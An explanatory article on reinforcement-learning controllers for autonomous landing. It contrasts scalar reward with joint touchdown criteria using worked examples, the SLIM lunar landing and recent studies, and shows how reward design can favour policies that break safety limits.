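# Joint Success Criteria and Scalar Reward in Autonomous Landing

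## What a landing controller must achieve and how a learned one is scored

Autonomous landing means bringing an aircraft, a spacecraft, a rocket stage or a drone to the ground under computer control. The landing is safe only if the vehicle's position, descent rate, sideways speed and tilt, among other quantities, are all within acceptable limits at touchdown. Engineers have traditionally written the control rule themselves from a mathematical model of the vehicle. Researchers now also use reinforcement learning to produce such rules. In this method, a program flies a simulated vehicle many thousands of times and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The reward is a single number, even though a safe landing must meet several limits at once.

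### The last seconds before contact

A light aeroplane flies the end of its approach on a straight, shallow path. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airplane Flying Handbook*, this path typically slopes at 3 degrees and the aircraft sinks at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute, roughly 2.5 to 5 metres per second. At 10 to 20 feet above the runway, the pilot begins the flare, gradually raising the nose to add lift and slow the descent while the engine goes to idle and the forward speed falls. An aircraft 20 feet up and sinking at 500 feet per minute will reach the runway in 2.4 seconds if it keeps descending at that rate. Flaring too high ends in an abrupt drop and flaring too low ends in a hard or flat landing, according to *Landing With Flair*, a guide from the US pilots' association AOPA. Naval aircraft land on carriers without slowing their descent, but AOPA warns pilots of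 less sturdy aeroplanes against doing the same at 500 to 700 feet per minute.

A rocket stage has no wings to correct its course and usually gets only one landing attempt. Blackmore (2017), writing from SpaceX in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets*, states that the company's Falcon 9 first stage must reach zero velocity at exactly zero altitude. The stage crashes if it brakes too late, and if it stops too high, it starts to climb again and can only cut its engines and fall. Throttling a large engine down to a hover is difficult, and hovering wastes propellant.

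Landing requires precise engine timing. A hypothetical stage that falls at 50 metres per second and brakes at a steady 10 metres per second squared needs 50² / (2 × 10) = 125 metres to stop. If its engine lights a tenth of a second late and cannot brake any harder, the stage hits the ground at about 14 metres per second, ignoring air drag.

Besides stopping at the right height, the stage has to hit its target and arrive upright and stationary, because its legs can absorb only a limited impact. According to Blackmore, the Falcon 9 needs an accuracy of 10 metres or better on a ship and 30 metres or better at Cape Canaveral. Universe Today's *Watch SpaceX Falcon 9 Rocket Almost Stick Droneship Landing* describes two failed SpaceX landings at sea in 2015, in which the stages came down accurately at a barge but tipped in the final moments and were destroyed by a hard landing.

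A multirotor drone can hover, which gives it time that a rocket stage lacks. But it moves sideways by tilting, so a late correction against a gust adds tilt and sideways speed just before touchdown. Close to the ground, the drone's downwash also changes the lift of its rotors. If the pad is on a ship or a truck, the speeds that matter are those relative to the pad.

The touchdown state of any of these vehicles is its position, velocities, attitude (orientation, including tilt) and angular rates at first ground contact. Vertical speed largely sets the load on the wheels or legs. Horizontal speed can tip over a rocket or a drone, but an aeroplane needs some of it to keep flying. For short runways, the FAA advises touching down at the minimum controllable airspeed. Attitude determines which wheel or leg takes the load first, and a vehicle with a high angular rate may keep rotating after contact.

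A limit is a bound on one of these quantities, such as a vertical speed of at most 2 metres per second. The joint criterion requires every limit to hold in the same landing.

### Reinforcement learning in terms of a landing

A reinforcement-learning problem starts from a state, the set of numbers that describes the vehicle at one instant. In the simplified two-dimensional lander of Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, the state at step t is

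sₜ = (x, z, vₓ, v_z, θ, ω),

that is, horizontal position, altitude, horizontal and vertical velocity, pitch angle and pitch rate. An action uₜ is a command for thrust and attitude. The simulator computes the next state from the current state, the action and a random disturbance ξₜ such as a gust or sensor noise:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ, ξₜ).

The policy, written π, is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to commands. Observations can differ from the state because a real vehicle has imperfect sensors. In *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, Chowdhury and Joshi (2026) fly a simulated rocket through wind, turbulence and gusts. Their policy receives 29 scaled and noisy measurements, none of which gives the wind. Twenty times a second, it selects one of 18 combinations of thrust, pitch and roll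 commands. The simulator uses the true state to compute the reward and check the touchdown.

A rollout is one flight with a fixed policy, from a starting state to touchdown, crash or some other end. Training alternates between rollouts and adjustments to the policy. Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing*, trained a policy this way for a simulated Mars lander with four engines. They flew 120 rollouts from random starting conditions, adjusted the policy, and repeated this until they had flown 300,000 rollouts. During training the commands were partly random, so that the flights covered manoeuvres the policy would not otherwise have tried. They then tested the trained policy on 10,000 more flights.

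Two training algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes commands more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and clips each adjustment so the policy changes only a little at a time. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience from earlier flights and adds a bonus to the objective for keeping commands varied.

### Reward, return and discounting

At each step the simulator produces a reward rₜ, a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over one flight, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training maximises its average:

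J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], with the sum running from t = 0 to the final step T.

E is the average over starting states, disturbances and any randomness in the policy. The discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, determines how much less later rewards count.

Small changes in γ have large effects. *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (Chowdhury and Joshi, 2026), a companion study without the wind, uses γ = 0.995. At that setting, a reward 20 decisions away (one second in the simulator) counts for about 90 percent of its undiscounted value, and a reward 200 decisions away for about 37 percent. The study's baseline, an earlier policy, used γ = 0.85, at which a reward 20 decisions away counts for about 4 percent.

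This matters for landing because touchdown comes at the end of the flight. A designer can reward it directly with a terminal reward, a bonus or penalty given once, when the flight ends. On its own, a terminal reward is often too rare to learn from. Gaudet and colleagues point out that a policy issuing random commands has almost no chance of making a soft, upright landing on target, so it would not earn the bonus within a realistic number of training flights.

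The usual remedy is shaping reward, which guides learning during the flight. In the Mars lander, the main shaping term is a penalty for departing from a target velocity. That velocity points towards a spot 15 metres above the landing site and shrinks as the lander gets closer. Below 15 metres, the target velocity has no sideways component, which encourages a vertical descent. Other terms penalize thrust and excessive tilt. The sum also includes a joint criterion, in the form of a terminal bonus of 10 points that the lander earns only if it is within 5 metres of the target, moving at less than 2 metres per second, within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright in pitch and roll, and rotating at less than 0.2 radians per second.

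Gaudet and colleagues found that the terminal bonus worked best with a relatively large discount factor and the shaping terms with a smaller one, so they used a separate factor for each. With a single shared factor, adding the terminal bonus made performance worse.

Shaping can also change which policy is optimal. One form avoids this. Let Φ be any function of the state, for instance closeness to the pad, and let the shaping reward at each step be

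γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ).

When these terms are discounted and added over a flight of T steps, the intermediate values cancel and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is zero at the end of every flight, only the starting value remains, and no policy can influence that. The terms therefore shift every policy's average return by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Even so, some landing studies use other rewards. Gaudet and colleagues tried several functions of this kind without success before turning to the target velocity. Chowdhury and Joshi, in their study of landing in wind, reward the rocket for each unit of distance it closes, and they note that this term lacks the form that would leave the best policy unchanged.

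### A running total and a test at one moment

A return is a sum of quantities over time, and training averages these sums over flights. A joint criterion is a yes-or-no test of the touchdown state, regardless of how the vehicle got there. A wide margin on one limit cannot make up for breaking another.

Classical trajectory optimisation separates the objective from the requirements. In the standard formulation that Gaudet and colleagues give for comparison, the solver minimises fuel subject to a required final position and velocity. Their reinforcement-learning version uses a single reward signal that penalises both touchdown errors and control effort.

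Two invented landings show the difference. Both vehicles start 1,000 metres from the pad and earn 0.1 points for each metre they move closer. Both lose points for using fuel and for jerky control, and rewards are not discounted. A landing inside every limit earns a terminal reward of 20 points, and any other touchdown loses 20.

| | Smooth landing | Clumsy landing |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for approaching the pad | +99.9 | +99.3 |
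| Fuel | −12.0 | −35.0 |
| Jerky control | −2.0 | −25.0 |
| Terminal reward | −20.0 | +20.0 |
| **Return** | **65.9** | **59.3** |
| Distance from pad centre (limit 10 m) | 1 m | 7 m |
| Vertical speed (limit 2 m/s) | 2.6 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Horizontal speed (limit 1 m/s) | 0.2 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| Tilt (limit 5°) | 1° | 4° |
| **Joint criterion** | **Not met** | **Met** |

The smooth landing is efficient, accurate and nearly upright, and it has the higher return, but it hits the ground 30 percent faster than the limit. The clumsy landing wastes fuel and comes fairly close to every limit, but it breaks none. The order of the returns depends on the weights. If the penalty for a failed touchdown were 40 points instead of 20, the smooth landing would score 45.9, less than the clumsy one. Changing the weights would not change the last row of the table.

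### Average return, marginal success and joint success

Evaluations of landing policies use three measures that are easy to confuse. One is average return, the mean of the returns over a set of test flights, which estimates J. Its scale depends on the weights the designer chose, so a value of 60 under one reward function can't be compared with a value of 60 under another.

A marginal success rate is the share of landings that satisfy one given limit, regardless of the others, so a policy judged on four limits has four marginal rates. The joint success rate is the share of landings that satisfy all the limits together. Its estimate is the average score over the test flights, where a flight scores 1 if it satisfies every limit and 0 otherwise. Both kinds of rate depend on the operating distribution, which is the assumed spread of winds, weights, starting states and faults from which the test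 flights are drawn.

Suppose one policy produces the smooth landing nine times out of ten and the clumsy landing once. Its average return is 65.2. Its marginal success rates are 100 percent for position, horizontal speed and tilt, and 10 percent for vertical speed, so its joint success rate is 10 percent. A second policy that always produces the clumsy landing has a lower average return, 59.3, but all its success rates are 100 percent.

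The joint rate can also be lower than every marginal rate. If 5 landings in 100 are too fast and 5 are off the pad, both marginal rates are 95 percent. The joint rate is 95 percent if the same five landings exceeded both limits, and 90 percent if ten different landings exceeded one each. Jiang and Yang note that multiplying the marginal rates does not generally give the joint rate, because the dynamics of a landing couple the quantities to each other.

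Published results do not always include these rates. For their 10,000 test flights, Gaudet and colleagues list the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each touchdown quantity separately. The extremes show that every flight met the limits on speed, tilt and rotation that govern the terminal bonus, but the largest sideways miss was 5.2 metres, so at least one landing fell outside the 5-metre position limit. The joint success rate was therefore below 100 percent, but the exact rate cannot be calculated from separate minima and maxima.

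Even a "success rate" covers only the limits used in its test. In their study of landing in wind, Chowdhury and Joshi count a landing as successful if it meets limits on position, vertical speed and horizontal speed. They also report tilt at touchdown, but a rocket that leans too far still counts as a success if it meets those three limits.

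## Writing the touchdown requirement as limits that must all hold

On 20 January 2024, the Japanese space agency JAXA landed SLIM (Smart Lander for Investigating Moon), a small uncrewed probe, on a slope near a lunar crater. SLIM was meant to touch down within 100 metres of a chosen point, whereas earlier lunar landers had missed by kilometres. It landed about 55 metres from its target, but came to rest with its engines pointing upwards and its solar panels facing away from the Sun. Ground controllers switched it off less than three hours later to protect the battery.

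In *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Results from the Moon Landing*, project manager Sakai (2024) traces the problem to the last 34 seconds of flight. About 50 metres up, the combined thrust of the two main engines suddenly fell to about 55 percent, probably because one engine had lost its nozzle. The other engine could only just balance lunar gravity, so SLIM could not fully control its descent. The engines' sideways thrusts also no longer cancelled out, so the craft drifted east.

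| Touchdown quantity | Requirement | Reported value | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target | 100 m or less | About 55 m | Yes |
| Descent rate | 1.8 to 2.8 m/s | About 1.4 m/s | Slower than the range |
| Lateral velocity | Design range (no figure given) | Outside the range | No |
| Attitude | Design range (no figure given) | Outside the range | No |

JAXA's *Outcome for the Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM)'s Moon Landing* (2024) attributes the wrong resting attitude to the conditions in the last two rows, which an accurate position and a gentle descent did not offset.

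SLIM still counted as a success by the mission's own criteria. *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Project review press briefing* (Sakai, 2024) lists the minimum, full and extra success levels as achieved. Those criteria covered landing accuracy, navigation, the spacecraft's hardware and its operation after landing, which resumed once sunlight reached its solar panels. None limited lateral velocity or attitude at touchdown. A joint criterion built from the design ranges would have counted the landing as a failure.

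### The safe event

Jiang and Yang write the touchdown requirement as an intersection of events. If Sⱼ is the event that a landing satisfies limit j, the safe event for m limits is

S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₘ.

Most limits have the form |xⱼ| ≤ δⱼ, where xⱼ is the deviation of one touchdown quantity from its target and δⱼ is the tolerance.

Limit j has marginal success rate pⱼ = P(Sⱼ) and exceedance probability 1 − pⱼ. The joint success rate is P(S).

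The target can be nonzero. Jiang and Yang, whose simulated vehicle resembles an aircraft, measure horizontal speed as a departure from a desired speed. The specification also has to state whether each limit is one-sided or two-sided. SLIM's descent rate of 1.4 m/s satisfies a ceiling of 2.8 m/s but falls outside a range of 1.8 to 2.8 m/s. In a January 2024 briefing, Sakai attributed the bad outcome only to the other conditions, which amounts to treating the range as a ceiling.

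### Which quantities to limit

Three studies from 2026 show how much these criteria vary. Jiang and Yang use six limits, while Chowdhury and Joshi use four in their study of far-range rocket landing. In *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck*, Shankar, Prachand and colleagues (2026) land a drone on a platform that moves up and down like a ship's deck. The table gives the limits they use in simulation.

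| Quantity | Jiang and Yang | Chowdhury and Joshi | Shankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target | 0.20 | 16 units | 0.20 m |
| Vertical speed | 0.15 | 0.15 units per frame | 0.25 m/s |
| Horizontal speed | Within 0.15 of desired speed | 0.25 units per frame | No limit |
| Tilt | 0.10 (pitch only) | 10° | 12° in roll, 12° in pitch |
| Heading | No limit | No limit | 15° |
| Leg contact | At least 0.50 on each of two legs | No limit | No limit |

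Jiang and Yang state no units for their thresholds. Chowdhury and Joshi work in simulator units, with 60 frames to the second.

Leaving a quantity out of the criterion allows it to take any value. None of the three criteria limits angular rate, although Gaudet and colleagues limited it for their simulated Mars lander. The ship-deck criterion has no limit on horizontal speed, so a drone could slide across the deck at contact and still meet the criterion.

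### Which reference frame

For a fixed pad, it is enough to limit the drone's speed relative to the ground. A ship's deck also moves up and down, which changes the speed at which the drone meets it. The deck in Shankar and colleagues' experiments moves 0.70 metres between its lowest and highest points, with a mean period of 7.5 seconds. If that motion were a pure sine wave, the deck's vertical speed would peak at about 0.29 m/s. A drone descending at a steady 0.25 m/s relative to the Earth could then meet the deck at up to 0.54 m/s, more than twice the limit.

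Shankar and colleagues made a similar calculation with a measured record of ship motion. They treated every sample in the record as a possible touchdown time for a drone descending at a constant 0.5 m/s. At half of those times, the deck was rising, so the closing speed was above 0.5 m/s. They therefore defined the drone's position, speed and attitude relative to the deck.

The attitude limit also needs a stated reference, because the angle to the surface determines which leg lands first and the angle to gravity determines whether the vehicle topples. SLIM's landing site sloped about 15 degrees, so a craft standing squarely on all its legs there would already lean about 15 degrees from vertical.

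### Which instant, and for how long

The ground stops a vehicle very quickly, so a speed recorded just after contact may be close to zero even if the impact was severe. In their simulations, Shankar and colleagues therefore measure the speed one control step (a twentieth of a second) before first contact.

In Shankar and colleagues' real flights, the learned policy cuts the thrust when the landing gear is within 7 centimetres of the deck, and the drone drops the rest of the way. The policy does this itself because a standard autopilot switches off the motors only after the drone stops moving, which never happens on a moving deck. The researchers judge the landing by the speed at cut-off, with a limit of 0.5 m/s, and 49 of 51 flights met it. But the drone speeds up during the drop. The mean speed rose from 0.29 m/s at cut-off to 0.53 m/s at contact in flights guided by motion-capture cameras,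 and from 0.27 to 0.63 m/s in flights guided by the drone's own camera. Three drones moving at less than 0.1 m/s at cut-off hit the deck at about 0.9 m/s.

Shankar and colleagues report the speeds at cut-off and at contact, and argue that the speed at cut-off is the fair test of the policy because the policy has no control afterwards. That is reasonable for comparing policies, but a criterion for a safe landing should use the contact speed, because the airframe has to absorb the impact at that speed.

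Whether a lander meets the position limit also depends on when its position is measured. JAXA assessed SLIM's accuracy at an altitude of 50 metres, because below that height avoiding rocks took priority over reaching the original target. Two images taken at that height showed SLIM 3.4 and 10.2 metres from the target, and JAXA considers the first figure more representative because the engine had probably failed before the second image was taken. On the ground, SLIM was 55 metres from the target. It met its 100-metre limit at both heights, but it would have met a 20-metre limit only at an altitude of 50 metres.

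A vehicle can also meet the limits at first contact and then bounce or fall over. Jiang and Yang's contact limits exclude a touchdown on one leg, but they apply only at a single instant. Chowdhury and Joshi set a duration for a different task, hovering, which their rocket practises in the first stage of training. The rocket must keep its position, height, speeds and tilt within limits for 15 consecutive decisions, or three-quarters of a second. A landing criterion could similarly require every leg to stay on the ground and the tilt to stay small for several seconds after contact.

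### Where the numbers come from

The vertical-speed limit should follow from what the landing gear can absorb. If the gear compresses by a distance d and the vehicle can withstand a steady deceleration a, the highest acceptable speed is √(2ad). A hypothetical vehicle with 0.1 metres of travel and a tolerable deceleration of 20 m/s² could land at up to 2 m/s. JAXA's *SLIM Project Press Kit* describes crushable aluminium lattices at the lander's five contact points. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so small excesses matter. At 1.4 m/s, SLIM had a quarter of the vertical kinetic energy it would have had at the top of its design range.

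The position limit depends on the size of the pad, the size of the vehicle and the error in its position estimate. On a pad 10 metres in radius, a vehicle whose legs reach 3 metres from its centre and whose navigation may be 1 metre off should land within 6 metres of the pad's centre. SLIM's obstacle-avoidance system similarly searched for a safe area that included the craft's footprint and its guidance error. Chowdhury and Joshi's limit of 16 units is the full radius of their pad, so their rocket can pass with its centre just inside the edge and some of its legs outside.

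Researchers often choose thresholds for convenience rather than calculating them from what the structure can withstand. Chowdhury and Joshi took theirs from an earlier simulator. If the simulator's gravity represents Earth's, one unit of length is about 0.39 metres, so the vertical limit is about 3.5 m/s and the horizontal limit about 5.8 m/s. The horizontal limit is nearly three times the speed that Gaudet and colleagues allow for their terminal bonus. For landings on moving platforms, Shankar and colleagues use 0.25 m/s in simulation and 0.5 m/s in flight, and they cite an earlier study by Angelis and colleagues that allows 1.5 m/s at contact. Success rates measured against thresholds this different are not comparable.

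### When separate limits miss a combined danger

Setting a separate limit on each quantity assumes that its safe range does not depend on the others, but the safe range of sideways speed can depend on tilt. If a lander is drifting sideways when its leading foot catches on the ground, it starts to pivot over that foot and topples if its centre of mass passes beyond it. When the lander is already leaning in the direction of drift, its centre of mass has less far to go, so a lower speed is enough to topple it.

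A simple model gives the size of the effect. Take an invented lander on Earth with its centre of mass 2 metres above the ground and its feet 1 metre to either side. The distance L from a foot to the centre of mass is 2.24 metres, and when the lander is upright the line between them leans 26.6 degrees from vertical. A tilt of θ towards the drift reduces that angle to β = 26.6° − θ. Treat the mass as concentrated at one point and ignore the vertical motion. When the foot catches, only the part of the sideways velocity v that turns the body about the foot remains, which is v cos β. The lander topples if this motion has enough energy to lift the centre of mass over the foot:

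½(v cos β)² > gL(1 − cos β).

Solving for v gives the speed at which it tips:

v_tip = √(2gL(1 − cos β)) / cos β.

An upright lander falls over if it drifts faster than 2.4 m/s, and one tilted by 10 degrees falls over above 1.4 m/s. If the specification sets separate limits of 2 m/s for drift and 10 degrees for tilt, an upright lander drifting at 2 m/s stays up, and so does one tilted by 10 degrees with no drift. But a lander that drifts at 2 m/s while tilted by 10 degrees meets both limits and still falls over.

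In the left-hand diagram, # marks the touchdowns that meet both separate limits. In the right-hand diagram, it marks those where the vehicle stays upright in the model.

```
Sideways     Separate limits           Tip-over model
speed

2.5 m/s      .  .  .  .  .  .  .       .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2.0 m/s      #  #  #  #  #  .  .       #  #  .  .  .  .  .
1.5 m/s      #  #  #  #  #  .  .       #  #  #  #  .  .  .
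1.0 m/s      #  #  #  #  #  .  .       #  #  #  #  #  #  .
0.5 m/s      #  #  #  #  #  .  .       #  #  #  #  #  #  #
0.0 m/s      #  #  #  #  #  .  .       #  #  #  #  #  #  #

Tilt (deg)   0     5     10    15      0     5     10    15
```

The separate limits form a box, but the safe region has a sloping edge. The vehicle topples at four of the 25 points in the box, all towards the box's upper right corner, and stays upright at five points outside it.

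One remedy is to shrink the box. Lowering the sideways limit to 1.4 m/s removes the dangerous corner but also rejects some safe landings. Another is to add a limit on the combination, such as

v/2.1 + θ/26 ≤ 1,

with v in metres per second and θ in degrees. This line lies slightly inside the safe region of the model. It is one more event in the intersection, so the definition of S keeps the same form.

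Real legs flex and slide, so an engineer would need detailed simulations or drop tests to find the true boundary. SLIM is a real example of the interaction. Its main leg was planned to touch first, and the craft would then tip forward onto its front legs. In JAXA's *Landing on the Moon*, a member of the project team gives a small model the wrong horizontal velocity, and it comes to rest standing vertically instead of tipping forward.

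### Measuring how close a landing came

A pass-or-fail result does not distinguish a comfortable landing from a narrow one. The worst normalised margin does:

M = minⱼ (1 − |xⱼ|/δⱼ).

Each term is the unused fraction of one limit, and M is the smallest term. If M is zero or more, every limit holds. If M is negative, at least one limit is exceeded, and the size of M is the largest excess as a fraction of its limit.

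The two invented landings from the previous section have these margins:

| | Smooth landing | Clumsy landing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from pad centre | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Vertical speed | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| Horizontal speed | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Tilt | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Average margin | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| **Worst margin, M** | **−0.30** | **0.10** |

Averaging the margins favours the landing that is too hard, because three good values outweigh one bad one. Taking the minimum prevents that.

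M must be computed for each flight before averaging over flights. Its value also depends on how the limits are written. SLIM's descent rate has a margin of 0.5 under a ceiling of 2.8 m/s, but a margin of −0.8 under a range of 1.8 to 2.8 m/s, where the target is the midpoint, 2.3 m/s, and the tolerance is 0.5 m/s. A margin of 0.1 may be ample for a quantity that hardly varies between flights but risky for one that varies a lot, because M is not a probability.

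The same minimum appears in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Each requirement in this language has a robustness value, a number that is positive if the requirement holds and negative if it fails. A few rules determine it:

- For a single limit at a given moment, the robustness is the margin.
- For several requirements joined by "and", it is the smallest of their values.
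- For "always", it is the smallest value over the period in question.
- For "eventually", it is the largest value over the period.

With normalised margins, the robustness of the requirement "every limit holds at touchdown" equals M. If M is 0.1, each ratio |xⱼ|/δⱼ could rise by up to 0.1 without breaking a limit.

The "always" rule extends the criterion to the flight path. This is useful because a vehicle may be unable to land safely well before it touches the ground. Shankar and colleagues monitor such a condition during the descent, although they do not express it in temporal logic. Their stopping margin is

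h = (d − d_min) − (v² − v_L²)/(2a),

where d is the drone's height above the deck, d_min is an allowance for the landing gear and the position of the deck marker, v is the closing speed, v_L is the acceptable touchdown speed and a is the braking that the drone can rely on. The last term is the distance needed to slow down from v to v_L. With their values of 0.3 m/s for v_L and 0.7 m/s² for a, a drone closing at 0.8 m/s needs 0.39 metres beyond d_min. A negative h means that it can no longer slow down in time.

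The robustness of "h is always at least zero" is the smallest h during the descent. To combine it with the touchdown limits, a designer can divide this minimum by a reference length and take the smaller of the result and M. A requirement to remain stable for a while, as in Chowdhury and Joshi's hover task, uses both time rules. To compute its robustness, a designer takes the smallest margin within each 15-decision window, then the largest of those values.

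### What marginal rates reveal about the joint rate

Marginal rates alone do not fix the joint rate, but they do bound it:

max(0, Σpⱼ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(S) ≤ minⱼ pⱼ.

The upper bound holds because every safe landing satisfies every limit, so safe landings cannot be more common than landings that satisfy the hardest one. For the lower bound, the share of landings that break at least one limit is largest when no landing breaks two, and it then equals the sum of the exceedance probabilities, Σ(1 − pⱼ). Subtracting this sum from 1 gives the lower bound, Σpⱼ − (m − 1).

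If each of six limits holds in 99 percent of landings, the share of landings that meet all six can range from 94 percent, when no landing breaks more than one limit, to 99 percent, when all the failures occur in the same landings. If the failures were statistically independent, the expected share would be 0.99⁶, or 94.1 percent, slightly above the minimum.

The bounds are much wider for weaker controllers. If ten limits each hold 90 percent of the time, the joint rate could be anything from 0 to 90 percent.

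Where a real controller falls within the bounds depends on why its landings fail. A shared cause moves the joint rate towards the upper bound, because several limits break in the same flight. SLIM's engine failure, for example, put both lateral velocity and attitude out of range. According to Sakai's December 2024 review, the small thrusters probably fired at the same moment as the main engine and reduced its propellant pressure. Unburned propellant then collected for about a second before it ignited and damaged the nozzle. Trade-offs between limits move the joint rate towards the lower bound. A controller that can correct its position only by tilting may miss the pad on some landings and touch down on it with too much tilt on others.

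A designer who has only marginal rates can still guarantee a joint rate by dividing the allowed failures among the limits. For six limits and a joint rate of at least 99 percent, the exceedance probabilities must add up to no more than 1 percent. An equal split allows each limit to be exceeded once in 600 landings, a marginal rate of about 99.83 percent. This may be stricter than necessary if failures tend to coincide. If the test logs keep all the touchdown values of each flight together, the evaluator can instead count the landings that met every limit.

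## Why a policy can earn a high return and still break a limit

Training raises a policy's average return, but several common features of reward functions can keep the joint success rate from rising with it. The calculations below use a hypothetical lander that makes 20 decisions a second and touches down after 30 seconds, or 600 decisions. Its limits are 10 metres from the pad centre, 2 m/s of vertical speed and 5 degrees of tilt.

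### One touchdown quantity pays for another

Many reward functions add up weighted penalties, and the weights determine how much a smaller error in one touchdown quantity can offset a larger error in another. Suppose the lander loses 2 points for each metre from the pad centre and 10 points for each m/s of vertical speed. A touchdown 8 metres out at 1.8 m/s meets both the distance and speed limits and loses 16 + 18 = 34 points. A touchdown 1 metre out at 2.6 m/s breaks the speed limit but loses only 2 + 26 = 28 points.

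Raising the weight on speed above 17.5 points per m/s makes the safe landing in this pair score higher. But the weight must exceed 990 to rank a touchdown 9.9 metres out at 1.99 m/s above one at the pad centre at 2.01 m/s, and pairs closer to the speed limit need an even higher weight. The speed limit is a step, which no finite weight can reproduce. A terminal reward does contain a step, but rewards from the rest of the flight can outweigh it.

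### Hundreds of small rewards outweigh one touchdown

Over 600 decisions, a difference of 0.05 points per decision adds up to 30 points. If a safe touchdown earns 10 points and a failed one loses 10, a policy that collects the extra 0.05 for smooth control and then lands too hard finishes 10 points ahead of a rougher policy that lands safely. The balance between in-flight and terminal rewards also depends on the control rate. If the designer moves from 20 to 50 decisions a second without changing the rewards, the in-flight total grows by a factor of 2.5 and the terminal reward stays the same.

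In-flight rewards can even make hovering earn a higher return than landing. If hovering near the pad earns 0.1 points per decision and a safe landing earns 50, a policy that hovers for more than 500 decisions (25 seconds) until the simulation times out earns more than one that lands at once.

This problem is common outside landing. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 of them rewarded behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the lane centre, as well as the outcomes that matter. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A penalty on tilt could similarly discourage a drone from tilting, which it has to do to correct its drift in a gust.

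### Discounting shrinks the touchdown as seen from the start

Discounting can make a risk taken early in the descent look small because the possible loss comes much later. For example, a steeper descent might immediately save fuel worth 1 point of reward but add 10 percentage points to the chance of losing a 100-point terminal reward 600 decisions later.

| Discount factor | 100 points at touchdown, valued at the start | Cost of the added risk, valued at the start |
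|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 0.995 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.024 |

With a discount factor of 0.995 or 0.99, the steeper descent has the higher return. One second before contact, even a factor of 0.99 leaves the terminal reward at 82 percent of its value, so there is still an incentive to brake, but the vehicle may already be going too fast to stop.

### Averages hide rare failures, and caps hide severe ones

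An average return doesn't show how much the results vary. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 points with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second policy averages 5.5, so training favours it.

Rare failures barely change the average return. If one landing in 1,000 fails and the failure lowers that landing's return by 120 points, the average falls by 0.12. If the other returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over 1,000 test flights has a standard error of about 0.3, so the drop is too small to detect reliably.

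Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, warn that a very large penalty can make training numerically unstable, so designers have a reason to keep penalties small. But capping the penalty removes the difference in score between a mild crash and a bad one. Suppose the lander loses 10 points for each m/s above the 2 m/s limit, up to a maximum of 20. Touchdowns at 4 m/s and 12 m/s then lose the same 20 points, although the faster one has nine times the kinetic energy. If braking from 12 to 4 m/s uses 6 points of fuel, the 12 m/s crash earns the higher return. Early in training, a policy that still crashes therefore gets no credit for slowing down until it lands at less than 4 m/s.

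### A limit is missing from the reward

If the reward has no term for tilt, otherwise identical touchdowns at 3 degrees and 15 degrees earn the same reward. If the 15-degree approach saves fuel worth half a point of reward, training will favour it and the policy will break the 5-degree limit. Knox and colleagues recommend eight checks for any reward function, including one for missing quantities. A designer can apply this check by looking for a reward term that responds to each limit.

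### When the less safe policy ranks higher

A short derivation shows when the less safe of two policies has the higher average return, a possibility that Jiang and Yang point out. Let a safe landing be worth G points more than a failed one, let p be the joint success rate, and let F be the average of everything else in the return. Then

J = F + G·p.

Suppose policy A is safer by Δp, and policy B collects D more points elsewhere. The difference in their average returns is

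J(B) − J(A) = D − G·Δp,

so the less safe policy ranks higher whenever D > G·Δp.

For example, policy A always lands safely and earns 100 points. Policy B earns 115 points in the 90 percent of flights that end safely and −20 in the rest, for an average of 0.9 × 115 − 0.1 × 20 = 101.5. B gains D = 15 points in flight, and success is worth G = 135 points, so B's lower success rate reduces its average return by G·Δp = 135 × 0.1 = 13.5 points. Training favors B because its average return is 1.5 points higher, even though it fails in one landing out of ten.

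The table shows how much success must be worth for A to rank first.

| A's lead in joint success rate, Δp | G must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 |
| 0.001 | 15,000 |
| 0.000001 | 15,000,000 |

Only the ratio of G to D matters, so shrinking the other rewards has the same effect as enlarging G.

The condition also gives the added risk of failure that a reward function allows, D/G, which is 15/135, or 11 percent, in the example. A designer can ask whether anyone would accept 11 more failed landings in 100 for a gain worth 15 points. Knox and colleagues recommend this kind of check, comparing the risk at which two options have the same expected return with the risk people would accept. Most of the driving reward functions they examined failed it.

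A very large G causes other problems. When the touchdown can change the return by 15 million points, a neural network's estimates of the return will hardly reflect a 15-point difference in fuel. The penalty also has no effect on training until a flight incurs it. If a policy fails once in a million landings, there is a 74 percent chance of seeing no failures in 300,000 training flights, the number Gaudet and colleagues used.

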